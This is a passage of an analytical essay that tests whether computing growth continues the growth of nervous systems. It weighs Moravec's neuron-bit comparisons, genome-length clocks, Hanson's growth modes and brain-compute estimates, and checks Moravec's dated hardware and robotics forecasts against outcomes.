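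Critics can reply that a trend cannot fail if its supporters may choose a new measure whenever the old one slows. This freedom also exaggerates growth. Suppose that five measures of computing improve by an average of five doublings in a decade, with a standard deviation of two. The best of the five will improve by about 7.3 doublings on average. Anyone who picks it afterwards will report a doubling time of 1.4 years, although the typical measure doubled every two years.

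Jurvetson's chart has a related problem with numerical precision. It includes Nvidia's Hopper chips, whose 8-bit performance he highlights. An 8-bit operation handles a quarter as many bits as a 32-bit one, so a chart that counts them equally can gain two doublings from a switch to 8-bit operations, even if the chips process no more bits. The last point on the chart is a prediction for 2026 of how an existing chip would perform if its maker used a newer manufacturing process.

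The defenders are right that a new technology should count if it does the old work better. Transistor computers could do everything that tube computers did, so the switch did not change what was being measured. Graphics processors do the old work better only when many small processors can share a task, as they can for most of the arithmetic in AI. Tasks whose steps must follow one another still depend on the speed of a single core. The claim of uninterrupted growth is therefore much stronger for AI than for computing in general.

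Jurvetson expects the trend of the past 128 years to continue for the next 20. At the chart's average rate, a dollar would buy about 1,900 times as much computation in 2044 as in 2024. This forecast could be proved wrong if he fixed the unit of computation in advance, for example by using bit-operations per second, which Epoch AI uses to compare chips with different precision.

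## Whether the two records are one process

Claim (d), that the growth of computing continues the growth of nervous systems, rests mainly on Moravec's comparison of the number of neurons in animals with the number of bits that common large computers could store. Both numbers rose from a few hundred to about 100 billion, but the number of bits did so roughly ten million times as fast.

### Bits and neurons

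Moravec dates both series, so each stage of computing can be matched with the animals that had about as many neurons as the computers had bits. The table uses 300 for "a few hundred", as before. The last column shows the geological time between two rows divided by the time between the matching stages of computing.

| Bits or neurons | Computers | Animals | Ratio since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
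| 300 | 1940, telephone relays | 570 million years ago, wormlike animals | – |
| 100,000 | 1955, rotating magnetic memory | 470 million, first vertebrates | 6.7 million |
| A few million | 1965, magnetic cores | 370 million, first amphibians | 10 million |
| Several billion | 1995, larger systems | 65 million, early primates | 10 million |
| 20 billion | 2000, well-equipped personal computers | 30 million, apes | 7 million |
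| 100 billion | 2005, standard computers (forecast) | Today, humans | 6 million |

Over the whole table, 65 years of computing correspond to 570 million years of evolution, a ratio of 8.8 million. Moravec rounds this to ten million, or a decade of computing for every hundred million years of evolution.

He points out that matching one bit to one neuron is arbitrary and does not affect the slope. If a neuron is worth $k$ bits, the neuron line on a semi-log plot moves up by $\log_2 k$ doublings and keeps its slope. Storage in the table doubles every 2.3 years, so computers reach each animal's level $2.3\log_2 k$ years later. With $k = 1{,}000$, they match humans in 2028 instead of 2005, but the ratio stays the same. The ratio is exactly unchanged only if both lines are straight. If either bends, a different $k$ pairs different stretches of the two curves and changes the ratio.

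The choice of animals and machines matters more. Moravec's table looks smooth because it leaves out the dinosaurs, which he credits with several billion neurons 220 million years ago. The table pairs the computers of 1995 with the early primates. Matching those computers with the dinosaurs instead gives a ratio of 5 million between 1965 and 1995 and 38 million over the next five years.

The last row was a forecast that came true later than predicted. A typical new personal computer in 2005 had at most about 8 billion bits of working memory, and 100 billion became ordinary only in the late 2010s. Changing the date to 2018 lowers the last ratio to below 2 million. Personal computers are also an odd match for the largest brains. IBM's ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer of 2000, had about 50 trillion bits of memory, and a series that ends with it doubles every 1.6 years.

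Ten million is still about right for these two quantities. The fastest estimate for brains, a doubling every 15 million years, and the slower storage series give a ratio of 6.5 million. Hanson's estimate of 34 million years and the faster storage series give 21 million.

Other quantities give very different ratios. Moravec also compares robots with living things by their behaviour. He likens the light-seeking "tortoises" that the psychologist William Grey Walter built around 1950 to bacteria, and the first computer-controlled robots, from around 1970, to the first animals with nervous systems, which appeared about 550 million years ago. The oldest fossil bacteria are roughly 3.5 billion years old, so robotics covered 3 billion years of evolution in two decades, a ratio of 150 million.

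### Three meanings of "special case"

The statement that Moore's law is a special case of an older trend could mean any of three things:

- **One curve.** Brains and computers lie on the same line of growth.
- **One law.** Both grow exponentially, each at its own rate.
- **One mechanism.** The same causes produce both kinds of growth.

The two records cannot lie on a single exponential curve, because such a curve has one doubling time and theirs differ by a factor of about ten million. At one doubling every 20 million years, 85 years of growth would add only 0.0003 per cent. A curve with a shrinking doubling time could become steep enough, but it would not fit both records because they do not join end to end. Computing started almost 30 doublings below the level brains had reached. Relay computers stored a few hundred bits when elephants already had 257 billion neurons, and the growth of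 brains did not speed up when computing began.

The second meaning remains possible, but it predicts little. Savings at a fixed interest rate and bacteria in a fresh flask also grow exponentially, each at its own rate. If the rate can take any value, the law predicts only that each record will be a straight line on a semi-log plot, but both records curve. It does not predict the ratio of ten million or when computing would begin.

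The law would be more useful with a rule that determined the growth rates. Moravec suggests that nature carried out its evolutionary experiments at a roughly steady pace and that engineers could do the same. Engineers produce new generations faster, but this explains very little of the difference between the rates. If animals take five years per generation, one doubling takes 4 million generations. Computer makers bring out new models about every two years, so storage doubles in about one generation. Measured in generations, computing is still about 3.5 million times as fast. Almost all the difference comes from how much changes from one generation to the next, which depends on the mechanism.

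### Genomes as a longer record

*Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) looks for a common scale outside the brain, using the length of functional, non-repeated DNA. It excludes other DNA because some single-celled organisms have far more total DNA than humans do. The functional length doubles every 376 million years when plotted against the date each major group of organisms arose, and the paper compares this trend with Moore's law.

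Their line, extended backwards, reaches one base pair (a single "letter" of the genetic code) 9.7 billion years ago, with an uncertainty of 2.5 billion years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth as bacterial spores.

Their conclusion depends on the growth rate of the earliest genomes. A simple bacterium has about 500,000 functional base pairs, which is 19 doublings from a single base pair. At their growth rate, those doublings take 7.1 billion years. If life began on Earth and such bacteria existed 3.5 billion years ago, genomes had only a billion years to reach that size, so early genomes must have grown about seven times as fast as later ones.

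Sharov and Gordon expect early evolution to have been slow, because early life lacked both accurate ways to copy itself and a chemistry that could supply its building blocks. Some biologists think instead that it was fast, because there was little competition. Sharov and Gordon explain the exponential growth by feedback. A gene that improves copying helps every other gene, larger genomes contain more genes to duplicate and modify, and more complex bodies offer more tasks for new genes.

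They also disagree with Moravec about mass extinctions. They accept that survivors evolve many new forms after an extinction, but argue that these forms reuse existing cellular machinery and do not increase functional complexity.

Critics have objected to both the data and the extrapolation. Sharov's earlier paper, *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, relied on five data points: prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells), eukaryotes, worms, fish and mammals. The physicist Chris Adami, who reviewed it, called it "an example of how not to analyze data". He objected, among other things, that Sharov took a third of the pufferfish genome to be functional, when the original study had said only that genes occupied about a third of it. DNA outside genes can also have a function, by controlling when genes are active.

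Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, showed that errors in the dates bias the result. Random errors on the time axis flatten a fitted line, so it reaches one base pair too early. To correct this, they multiplied the slope by

$$\lambda = 1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2},$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the typical dating error and $\sigma_b$ is the spread of the true dates. They put these at roughly 0.5 and 1.36 billion years, which makes $\lambda$ about 1.14. The 95 per cent prediction interval around the corrected line then includes an origin 4.5 billion years ago.

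The corrected line still puts the origin at 8.5 billion years ago. Moving it to 4.5 billion would require a $\lambda$ of 2.7, which means typical dating errors of about 1.8 billion years. Marzban and colleagues therefore show that the data allow an origin on Earth, which is weaker than showing that the data favour one.

The dispute continues. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* (2026) reports that a study by Juckett, which used much larger data sets, agreed with Sharov and Gordon but included only minimal error analysis. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred* (2026) plots 25,987 genomes against the dates when their groups arose. But the genomes come from only twelve groups, such as fungi, fish and mammals, and each group provides only one date, however many genomes it contains. The plot also uses total genome length, the measure that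 Sharov and Gordon rejected.

Even if Sharov and Gordon's line for functional genomes is correct, it does not describe brains. Neuron numbers doubled about 19 times as fast as functional genomes. Sharov and Gordon accept that genome length cannot explain the difference between a mouse and a human, so they use other measures for later periods. Each switch makes growth look faster, but it also changes the quantity being measured. Brain size in hominins doubled every 3.2 million years, the number of Chinese characters doubled about every 800 years, and scientific papers and patents double every 15 to 25 years.

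Their forecast also differs from Moravec's. They see computing as one technology among many and expect the complexity of civilization to keep doubling about every 20 years.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson accepts that the growth rate changed and looks for a pattern in the changes. In the model that Hanson prefers, three exponential modes account for world economic output over the past two million years. He places the growth of brains before them:

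| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million years ago | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The three increases multiply to 5.4 million, within a factor of two of Moravec's ratio, although the last row describes the economy, not computers. If the next mode brings a similar increase, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later, more cautious version of the paper, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

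Hanson combines an older mode $x$ with a newer one $y$ by the formula

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}.$$

The larger $a$ is, the more suddenly the faster mode takes over. He estimates that $a$ is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which also made farming more productive.

The link to brains is the weakest part of the table. Hanson notes that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output and calls it a "reference mode". Without brain growth, only two increases remain from which to predict the next. His dates also depend on it. The next mode should have arrived by 1976 or 1996 if industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, but the date is 2072 if it lasts for as many as brain growth did. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson describes the data on the animal and forager eras as "pretty poor".

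Hanson's date for industry, 2020, allows a partial test. In his formula, when two modes contribute equally, the growth rate is the average of their rates, so the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years at that date. Growth was considerably slower. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. In Hanson's own test, which used data only up to 1900, the model predicted too little growth, 22-fold over the next century when the actual figure was 37-fold.

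Roodman also spells out what the model implies about the past. If the modes are separate exponentials, then farming and industry were already growing among our apelike ancestors two million years ago, on a scale too small to notice. He builds his own model on a single accelerating curve,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B},$$

where $y$ is world output and $s$ is a constant. As in Kurzweil's feedback equations, an exponent above 1 makes output infinite at a finite date. Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent. The median date for infinite output is 2047.

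Roodman does not expect infinite output, and suggests that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth imply. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated from a similar curve that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Roodman's curve also covers only the human economy, so it cannot connect brains with computers.

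### Milestones and energy

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer on two logarithmic axes, one for how long ago each milestone occurred and the other for the time until the next one. Milestones from fifteen different lists fall near a straight line, which he takes as evidence that biological and technological evolution are one accelerating process.

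The axes produce much of this line. The time until the next milestone cannot be longer than the time until the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal. People also tend to record recent events in more detail. Suppose someone chooses three milestones for every tenfold range of age, such as 1,000, 464 and 215 years ago, with the next range starting at 100. The gaps are 536, 249 and 115 years, always about 54 per cent of the milestone's age, so the points form a straight line whatever the events were.

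The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled one of the fifteen lists, criticized Kurzweil's selection of events. He also argued that complexity follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, and that innovation would be slowing by the late 2010s. Agreement among the lists is weak evidence against him, because their compilers probably learned much the same history and share a sense of which events were important.

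The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed a measure, "energy rate density", that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. It is the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. By his figures, it rises from about 0.0002 watts per kilogram in the Sun to 2 in animals, 15 in the human brain and 50 in modern society.

Power per kilogram misses nearly all the progress in computing. ENIAC weighed about 27 tonnes and used about 150 kilowatts, or 5.6 watts per kilogram. A laptop that weighs 1.5 kilograms and uses 30 watts has a value of 20 watts per kilogram. That is less than a fourfold increase, although the number of computations per joule rose by a factor of several hundred billion between 1946 and 2009. The measure works no better for brains, because small animals use more energy per kilogram than large ones, and a mouse scores about 20 times as high as an elephant.

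### What evolution and engineering share

In the third meaning of "special case", the two records share a mechanism but need not follow a single curve or keep a fixed ratio. *Spaces of the possible* (Wagner and Rosen, 2014) reviews nine features that biological and technological innovation share. In both, innovation proceeds by trial and error, similar inventions arise independently, and change comes in bursts separated by quiet periods. The two jumps in whale encephalization and the waves in chip density fit this last pattern.

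Solé, Valverde and colleagues (2013), in *The evolutionary ecology of technological innovations*, add that both kinds of evolution modify what already exists. Mammals kept their genes for building brains through the age of dinosaurs, and the first transistor computers kept much of the logic of tube machines. This cumulative reuse is probably the best candidate for a shared cause.

But reuse does not automatically give exponential growth. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *Biocosmology*, model living systems in which new things arise by combining existing ones, and describe their results as "far from being firmly established". In the simplest version of this idea, only pairs combine. If $M$ designs exist and each pair produces a new one at rate $\alpha$, then for large $M$

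$$\frac{dM}{dt} \approx \frac{\alpha}{2}M^2,$$

and the time to double from $M$ is $1/(\alpha M)$. Every doubling takes half as long as the one before. After the 28 doublings in Moravec's table, the doubling time would be 268 million times shorter. Neither record accelerated nearly that much, so if combination drives them, something else must hold it back. That could be energy and slow reproduction in animals, and cost and difficulty in engineering.

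Moravec's other proposed cause is competition, which is weaker for designs more complex than any that exist. McShea's tests can also be applied to computers. By the test of the minimum, computers resemble animals, because tiny computers still sell and animals with a few hundred neurons still thrive. The PIC10F200, a cheap control chip for simple devices, has 128 bits of working memory, fewer than Moravec's relay machines had.

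The two records differ when descendants are compared with their ancestors. In most lines of personal computers and phones, later models have more memory than earlier ones, so the trend is strongly driven. Among mammals, brain size shows a clear driven trend only in some orders, and the upper limit can rise through random spread alone. The two upper limits therefore probably rise for different reasons.

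Culture connects the two records more directly. Large brains made culture possible, and culture made computers possible. This supports Hanson's version of claim (d), in which one process enables the next, but it does not make them the same process. A useful mutation spreads only through an animal's descendants, over many generations, whereas engineers can learn of an invention within weeks and improve on it.

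### Foresight, copying and human demand

Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, asks whether technology might be a product of evolution. He notes the usual contrast that designers create technology on purpose, while species arise by natural selection. Solé and colleagues accept many of the parallels between technology and biological evolution but conclude that technology includes planned design that has no equivalent in nature.

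From the 1990s, semiconductor companies published shared roadmaps of the advances they would need to keep up with Moore's law. The forecast became a target, which helped make it come true. Engineers can support a technology for years while it performs worse than the existing one, whereas natural selection tends to remove a variant that is worse now, even if its distant descendants would have done better.

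Engineers also copy freely between lineages. Computer makers took the transistor from telephone research, and AI developers took graphics processors from video games. Animals rarely exchange genes across species, though bacteria do. A human brain packed as densely as a raven's would hold about 220 billion neurons instead of 86 billion, but mammals cannot copy the raven's design.

People can respond to slower progress by spending more. The chip industry increased its research effort 18-fold to keep density doubling on schedule. Nothing comparable happens in evolution, because mutations do not become more frequent when larger brains would be useful.

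Finally, computers do not reproduce. When Sharov and Gordon wrote, computer viruses were the only self-reproducing artificial agents they could name. This matters for the claim about disruptions because animals that survive an extinction rebuild their numbers by breeding. Computers that survived a collapse of civilization would wear out, and computing could grow again only if people still knew how to build computers, could restore the factories and wanted the machines enough to pay for them.

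## What the comparison predicted for machine intelligence

If computers are repeating the growth of nervous systems ten million times as fast, they should reach the level of a lizard, then a mouse, a monkey and a human, at predictable dates. Moravec made such forecasts for three decades. Matching one bit of memory to one neuron is arbitrary, so he needed another way to measure brains and computers in the same unit.

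### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec found his conversion rate in the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement, and programmers had written robot vision software that does the same. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, converts one into the other in four steps:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
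- The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

In his 2000 essay, Moravec raised his estimate of the instructions needed for a detection to "a few hundred" but kept his total for the brain at almost 100 million MIPS.

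The last step, scaling up from the retina to the brain, is the weakest. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which would make the brain at least 30,000 times as large. An adult human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is on average about a quarter of a millimetre thick. With these figures, the brain is only about 5,500 times as large, and the estimate falls to between 5 and 6 million MIPS.

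Scaling by neuron count lowers the estimate further. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which implies a million MIPS. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that he switched from neuron count to volume in the 1990s because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. With his figures, that choice changes the estimate a hundredfold.

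One of his two checks on the result uses memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio he finds in computers throughout their history. It is also 8,000 bits per neuron, while his comparison of growth rates used one bit. With the higher figure, his storage series would reach the human level around 2035 instead of 2005.

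Chess provides the other check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a human brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game.

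Many other fractions would have seemed just as plausible, and the fraction depends on the software. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, which by Moravec's conversion is about 320 MIPS, or 1/300,000 of a brain's computing power.

### Is a neuron more than a logic gate?

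Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, objects that futurologists count transistors, although each neuron handles information in far more complex ways than a transistor or logic gate. This is a good objection to matching neurons with bits, but a weaker one to the retina method, which starts from what a whole piece of tissue does.

The retina method still implies about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He assumes that an efficient program can imitate groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

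How much computing a brain needs therefore depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. His unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The requirement for deciding when 100 billion neurons fire varies enormously with the model:

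| Model of each neuron | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | $10^{13}$ |
| Izhikevich's simplified model of a firing neuron | $10^{15}$ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of the cell's electrical currents | $10^{17}$ |
| Deep network that imitates one detailed neuron | $10^{21}$ |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations a second are enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10 per cent chance that a brain requires more than $10^{21}$. He gives less weight to estimates based on the retina, because nobody knows how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina does or how closely the rest of the brain resembles it.

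In a newer estimate, Olin-Ammentorp (2025, *More than MACs*) assumes that the brain has between 100 trillion and a quadrillion synapses and that its neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average. This gives between 70 and 700 trillion synaptic operations a second. Moravec's 100 trillion is within this range and within the $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ that Carlsmith considers plausible.

But the second range covers more than 13 doublings. If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, as it has for AI chips, the top of the range becomes affordable 28 years after the bottom, so no forecast built on such estimates can be precise to within a decade.

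All these figures concern the computing needed to run a mind, not to create one. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses about $10^{10}$ operations per image but took about $10^{19}$ to train. Moravec anticipated part of this problem, expecting factories to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the trained programs into every robot.

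Training a model can take far more computation than running it. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the training of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, at about $10^{23}$ operations. A computer matching Moravec's estimate of human brainpower would need about 32 years to perform that many. GPT-3's training therefore used roughly as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to early adulthood, but the model fell well short of an adult's abilities.

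### The dated forecasts

Moravec revised his forecasts several times. In 1974 he estimated the brain at a trillion operations a second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could build such a machine in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer of that power in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to 10 trillion and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 100 trillion and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030.

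The last revision demanded 100 times as much computing per dollar, yet the date barely moved. Moravec explains that costs had begun to fall faster, as Nordhaus also found. The forecasts have fared very differently:

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | A millionfold gap between computers and brains could close in ten years | About a thousandfold short in 1990 |
| End of the 1970s | A supercomputer with a trillion operations a second in about 20 years | Correct |
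| 1998 | 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030 | Reached by 2025 for the arithmetic used in AI, but not for ordinary instructions |
| 2000 | 100 billion bits of memory standard within five years | Late 2010s |
| 2000 | Broadly competent robots with 5,000 MIPS, perhaps by 2010 | Computers were fast enough, but the robots did not appear |
| 2000 | Robots at the level of a mouse, then a monkey, then a human (no dates) | Language and programming came first |

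Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, derives in two ways the millionfold gap between the human brain and the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He first estimates that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-point image. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds for one such operation, which makes the visual system 1.6 million times faster by this estimate. He then estimates that 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every millisecond, produce 40 trillion bits a second, a few million times the PDP-10's output.

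He then calculated that $1,000 could already buy a machine almost as powerful as a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. The price of a transistor had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected cheap microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would reduce the total cost to a million dollars.

By his later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million dollars bought 1,000 MIPS. A million PDP-10s would have supplied nearly a million MIPS. Prices had still fallen steeply from the 1970s, when AI laboratories paid about a million dollars for 1 MIPS. The forecast failed largely because it started from the bulk price of processors and memory chips rather than the price of a finished computer.

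**Human-level hardware.** The forecast for a $1,000 computer was much more accurate. At the price Carlsmith gives for Nvidia's V100 chip in 2020, $1,000 bought about 10 trillion operations a second, enough to meet Moravec's estimate from the 1980s. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999, performs about 56 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and more than 100 trillion on 16-bit ones. The 16-bit speed also meets his later estimate, if only the price of the card is counted.

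That is nearly 17 doublings in 25 years from the 1,000 MIPS of a high-end personal computer in 2000, or one every 1.5 years. Moravec had expected a doubling every year or faster, but his range of two or three decades allowed for the slower pace.

The prediction succeeds only if we count the arithmetic done by a graphics processor. Moravec defined his scale by general-purpose computers, which can carry out any instructions in any order. A desktop processor with 16 cores that each complete four instructions per step, at 5 billion steps a second, reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of what the prediction requires. For AI, though, the graphics processor is the better measure.

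The prediction failed more clearly for memory. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less than the 100 million megabytes that Moravec's estimate requires. The largest of the 170 AI systems that Olin-Ammentorp surveyed holds 288 gigabytes, compared with an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes in a brain's synapses. Computers have not kept to one megabyte per MIPS, so the speed and memory of a human brain have become affordable at very different times.

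A typical desktop processor of 2010 had four cores, each running at about 3 billion steps a second. If each core completed two instructions per step, the chip did 24,000 MIPS, nearly five times what Moravec thought a lizard-like robot would need. He expected these robots to be as big as people and to be programmable by their owners for almost any simple chore.

The robots in people's homes in 2010 were mainly vacuum cleaners, and some models began to map rooms with lasers that year. Moravec had also predicted robot vacuum cleaners, including their low bodies and the docks where they recharge and empty their dust. He was roughly right about the first consumer product but wrong about what would follow it. The computing power was available, so something else was holding robots back.

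### Two predictions about the order of abilities

The comparison also predicts the order in which machines should acquire abilities, and this prediction doesn't depend on exact dates. In the 2000 essay, machines retrace the evolution of vertebrates through four generations of robots:

- With 5,000 MIPS, like a lizard, a robot handles only situations that its program covers.
- With 100,000 MIPS, like a mouse, it learns slowly from success and failure.
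- With 5 million MIPS, like a monkey, it rehearses tasks in a simulation of objects, people and customs.
- With 100 million MIPS, like a human, it reasons abstractly about the world it can already perceive and handle.

Moravec knew that programs already reasoned well in narrow fields. In 1996 the program EQP, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. On his scale, that computer had far less power than a goldfish. He argued that such programs manipulate symbols that mean nothing until a person interprets them, and that robots would supply the missing connection with physical reality. On this argument, general abstract reasoning should come last.

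Machines acquired these abilities in a different order. By 2025, language models could hold conversations on almost any subject, and experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on mostly software tasks.

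Household robots are far behind. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026) describes the puzzle that language models write, code and reason well but remain physically incompetent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (November 2026) reported the researcher Ege Erdil's forecast that by 2027 AI systems will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil expects rapid progress, but even this forecast implies that robots have not yet mastered ordinary housework.

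Robots have advanced more in navigation than in handling objects. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and self-guided warehouse vehicles, like those Moravec's company Seegrid developed, are established products. Both mostly need to navigate without touching anything. Robots have more difficulty handling varied objects in an unfamiliar home, a task Moravec's scheme assigns to the earliest generations of robots.

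Moravec also published a nearly opposite prediction. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. Arithmetic and memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers would therefore master theorem proving long before housework. This prediction fits the record much better, although language models became good at conversation, at least part of social interaction, before robots became good with their hands.

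The history of nervous systems shows how old different abilities are, but not whether machines should acquire the older ones earlier or later. If engineers must repeat evolution's steps, machines should acquire the oldest abilities first. But if abilities are hard to engineer because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining them, machines should acquire the newest first. Researchers call the second idea Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder for machines than reasoning.

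The order probably also depends on training data, which neither picture includes. The internet supplied an enormous amount of text and code, but there was no comparable record of robots or people handling objects with every movement and force measured. Animals gather such experience from birth, and evolution had no text to train brains on. This difference in data could reverse the order even if brains and computers needed equal computing power for each ability.

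Moravec still considers his forecast sound. In a New York magazine profile, reported in Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), he says that things are more or less on track. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), he concedes that he made one important mistake in expecting advanced AI to consist of modular programs with hand-written abilities, not neural networks that develop their abilities from data. He was partly right about this, though, since he wrote in 1998 that programs already learned most of their content from examples and would rely more on learning as computers grew.

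### What the fossil record adds to the forecast

The forecast of human-level hardware needs only three numbers. If a thousand dollars buys computing power $C_0$ at date $T_0$, if this amount doubles every $\tau$ years, and if a human brain requires $B$, then the machine arrives at

$$T = T_0 + \tau\,\log_2\frac{B}{C_0}.$$

In 2000 Moravec put $B/C_0$ at a million, which is 20 doublings. These would take 20 years at the 1990s pace of one doubling a year, or 30 years at the 1980s pace of one every 18 months.

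This formula does not include the growth rate of ancient nervous systems. That rate affects Hanson's projected date for a faster growth mode, but Moravec's date would be the same if brains had doubled every 34 million years instead of every 15 million, or had reached their present size in a single jump. The accuracy of Moravec's hardware forecast is therefore not evidence that brains grew exponentially or that computers are repeating the history of brains.

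The formula does use one biological fact, the size and activity of a living human brain. Extrapolating the cost of computing alone could have predicted equally well when $1,000 would buy 100 trillion operations a second, but it would have given no reason to choose that number. The estimate was useful in the 1970s, when the AI pioneer John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's estimate indicated that those computers were about a million times too slow.

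He could have learned much of this from engineering alone. His program for steering a robot vehicle took several minutes to process each camera image, so practical robot vision clearly needed far faster computers. Animals were more important as proof that intelligence was possible. In his 1978 essay, he used octopuses, birds and mammals to argue that intelligent behaviour had evolved more than once and should therefore be easier to build than people assumed.

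A later forecast tested more thoroughly whether biology helps predict machine intelligence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same foundation as Carlsmith, estimated when AI developers could afford to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas. *Biological Anchors*, her report, took a weighted average of several guesses at the computation required. One was $10^{45}$ operations, the estimated computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

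According to Alexander's retrospective, Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but badly underestimated improvements in algorithms, which made training about three times as efficient each year, not 1.3 times. Because of this and some smaller errors, effective computing, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that she and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected. With the higher rate, the date forecast by Davidson's version of the model moves from 2043 to about 2030. That is closer to what many forecasters now expect, but nobody can yet check it against what actually happens.

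Cotra's result would hardly have changed if she had kept only the biological anchor based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, because the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out. She therefore didn't need the one anchor that used the history of nervous systems.

The growth rate also determines how much the choice of target affects the predicted date. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the target shifts the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster rate.

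*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation required for AGI is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised her model, improved it mainly by replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates. If his estimates are better, the model's structure is useful without biology, but his estimates are also judgements about a system nobody has built yet.

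An accurate estimate of the brain's computing power mattered more in Moravec's forecast than in Cotra's, because Moravec relied only on the falling price of computing. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the forecast date by seven years. Better algorithms and larger budgets have since made forecasts less sensitive to the estimate but more dependent on trends in research and spending, which can't be learned from studying nervous systems.
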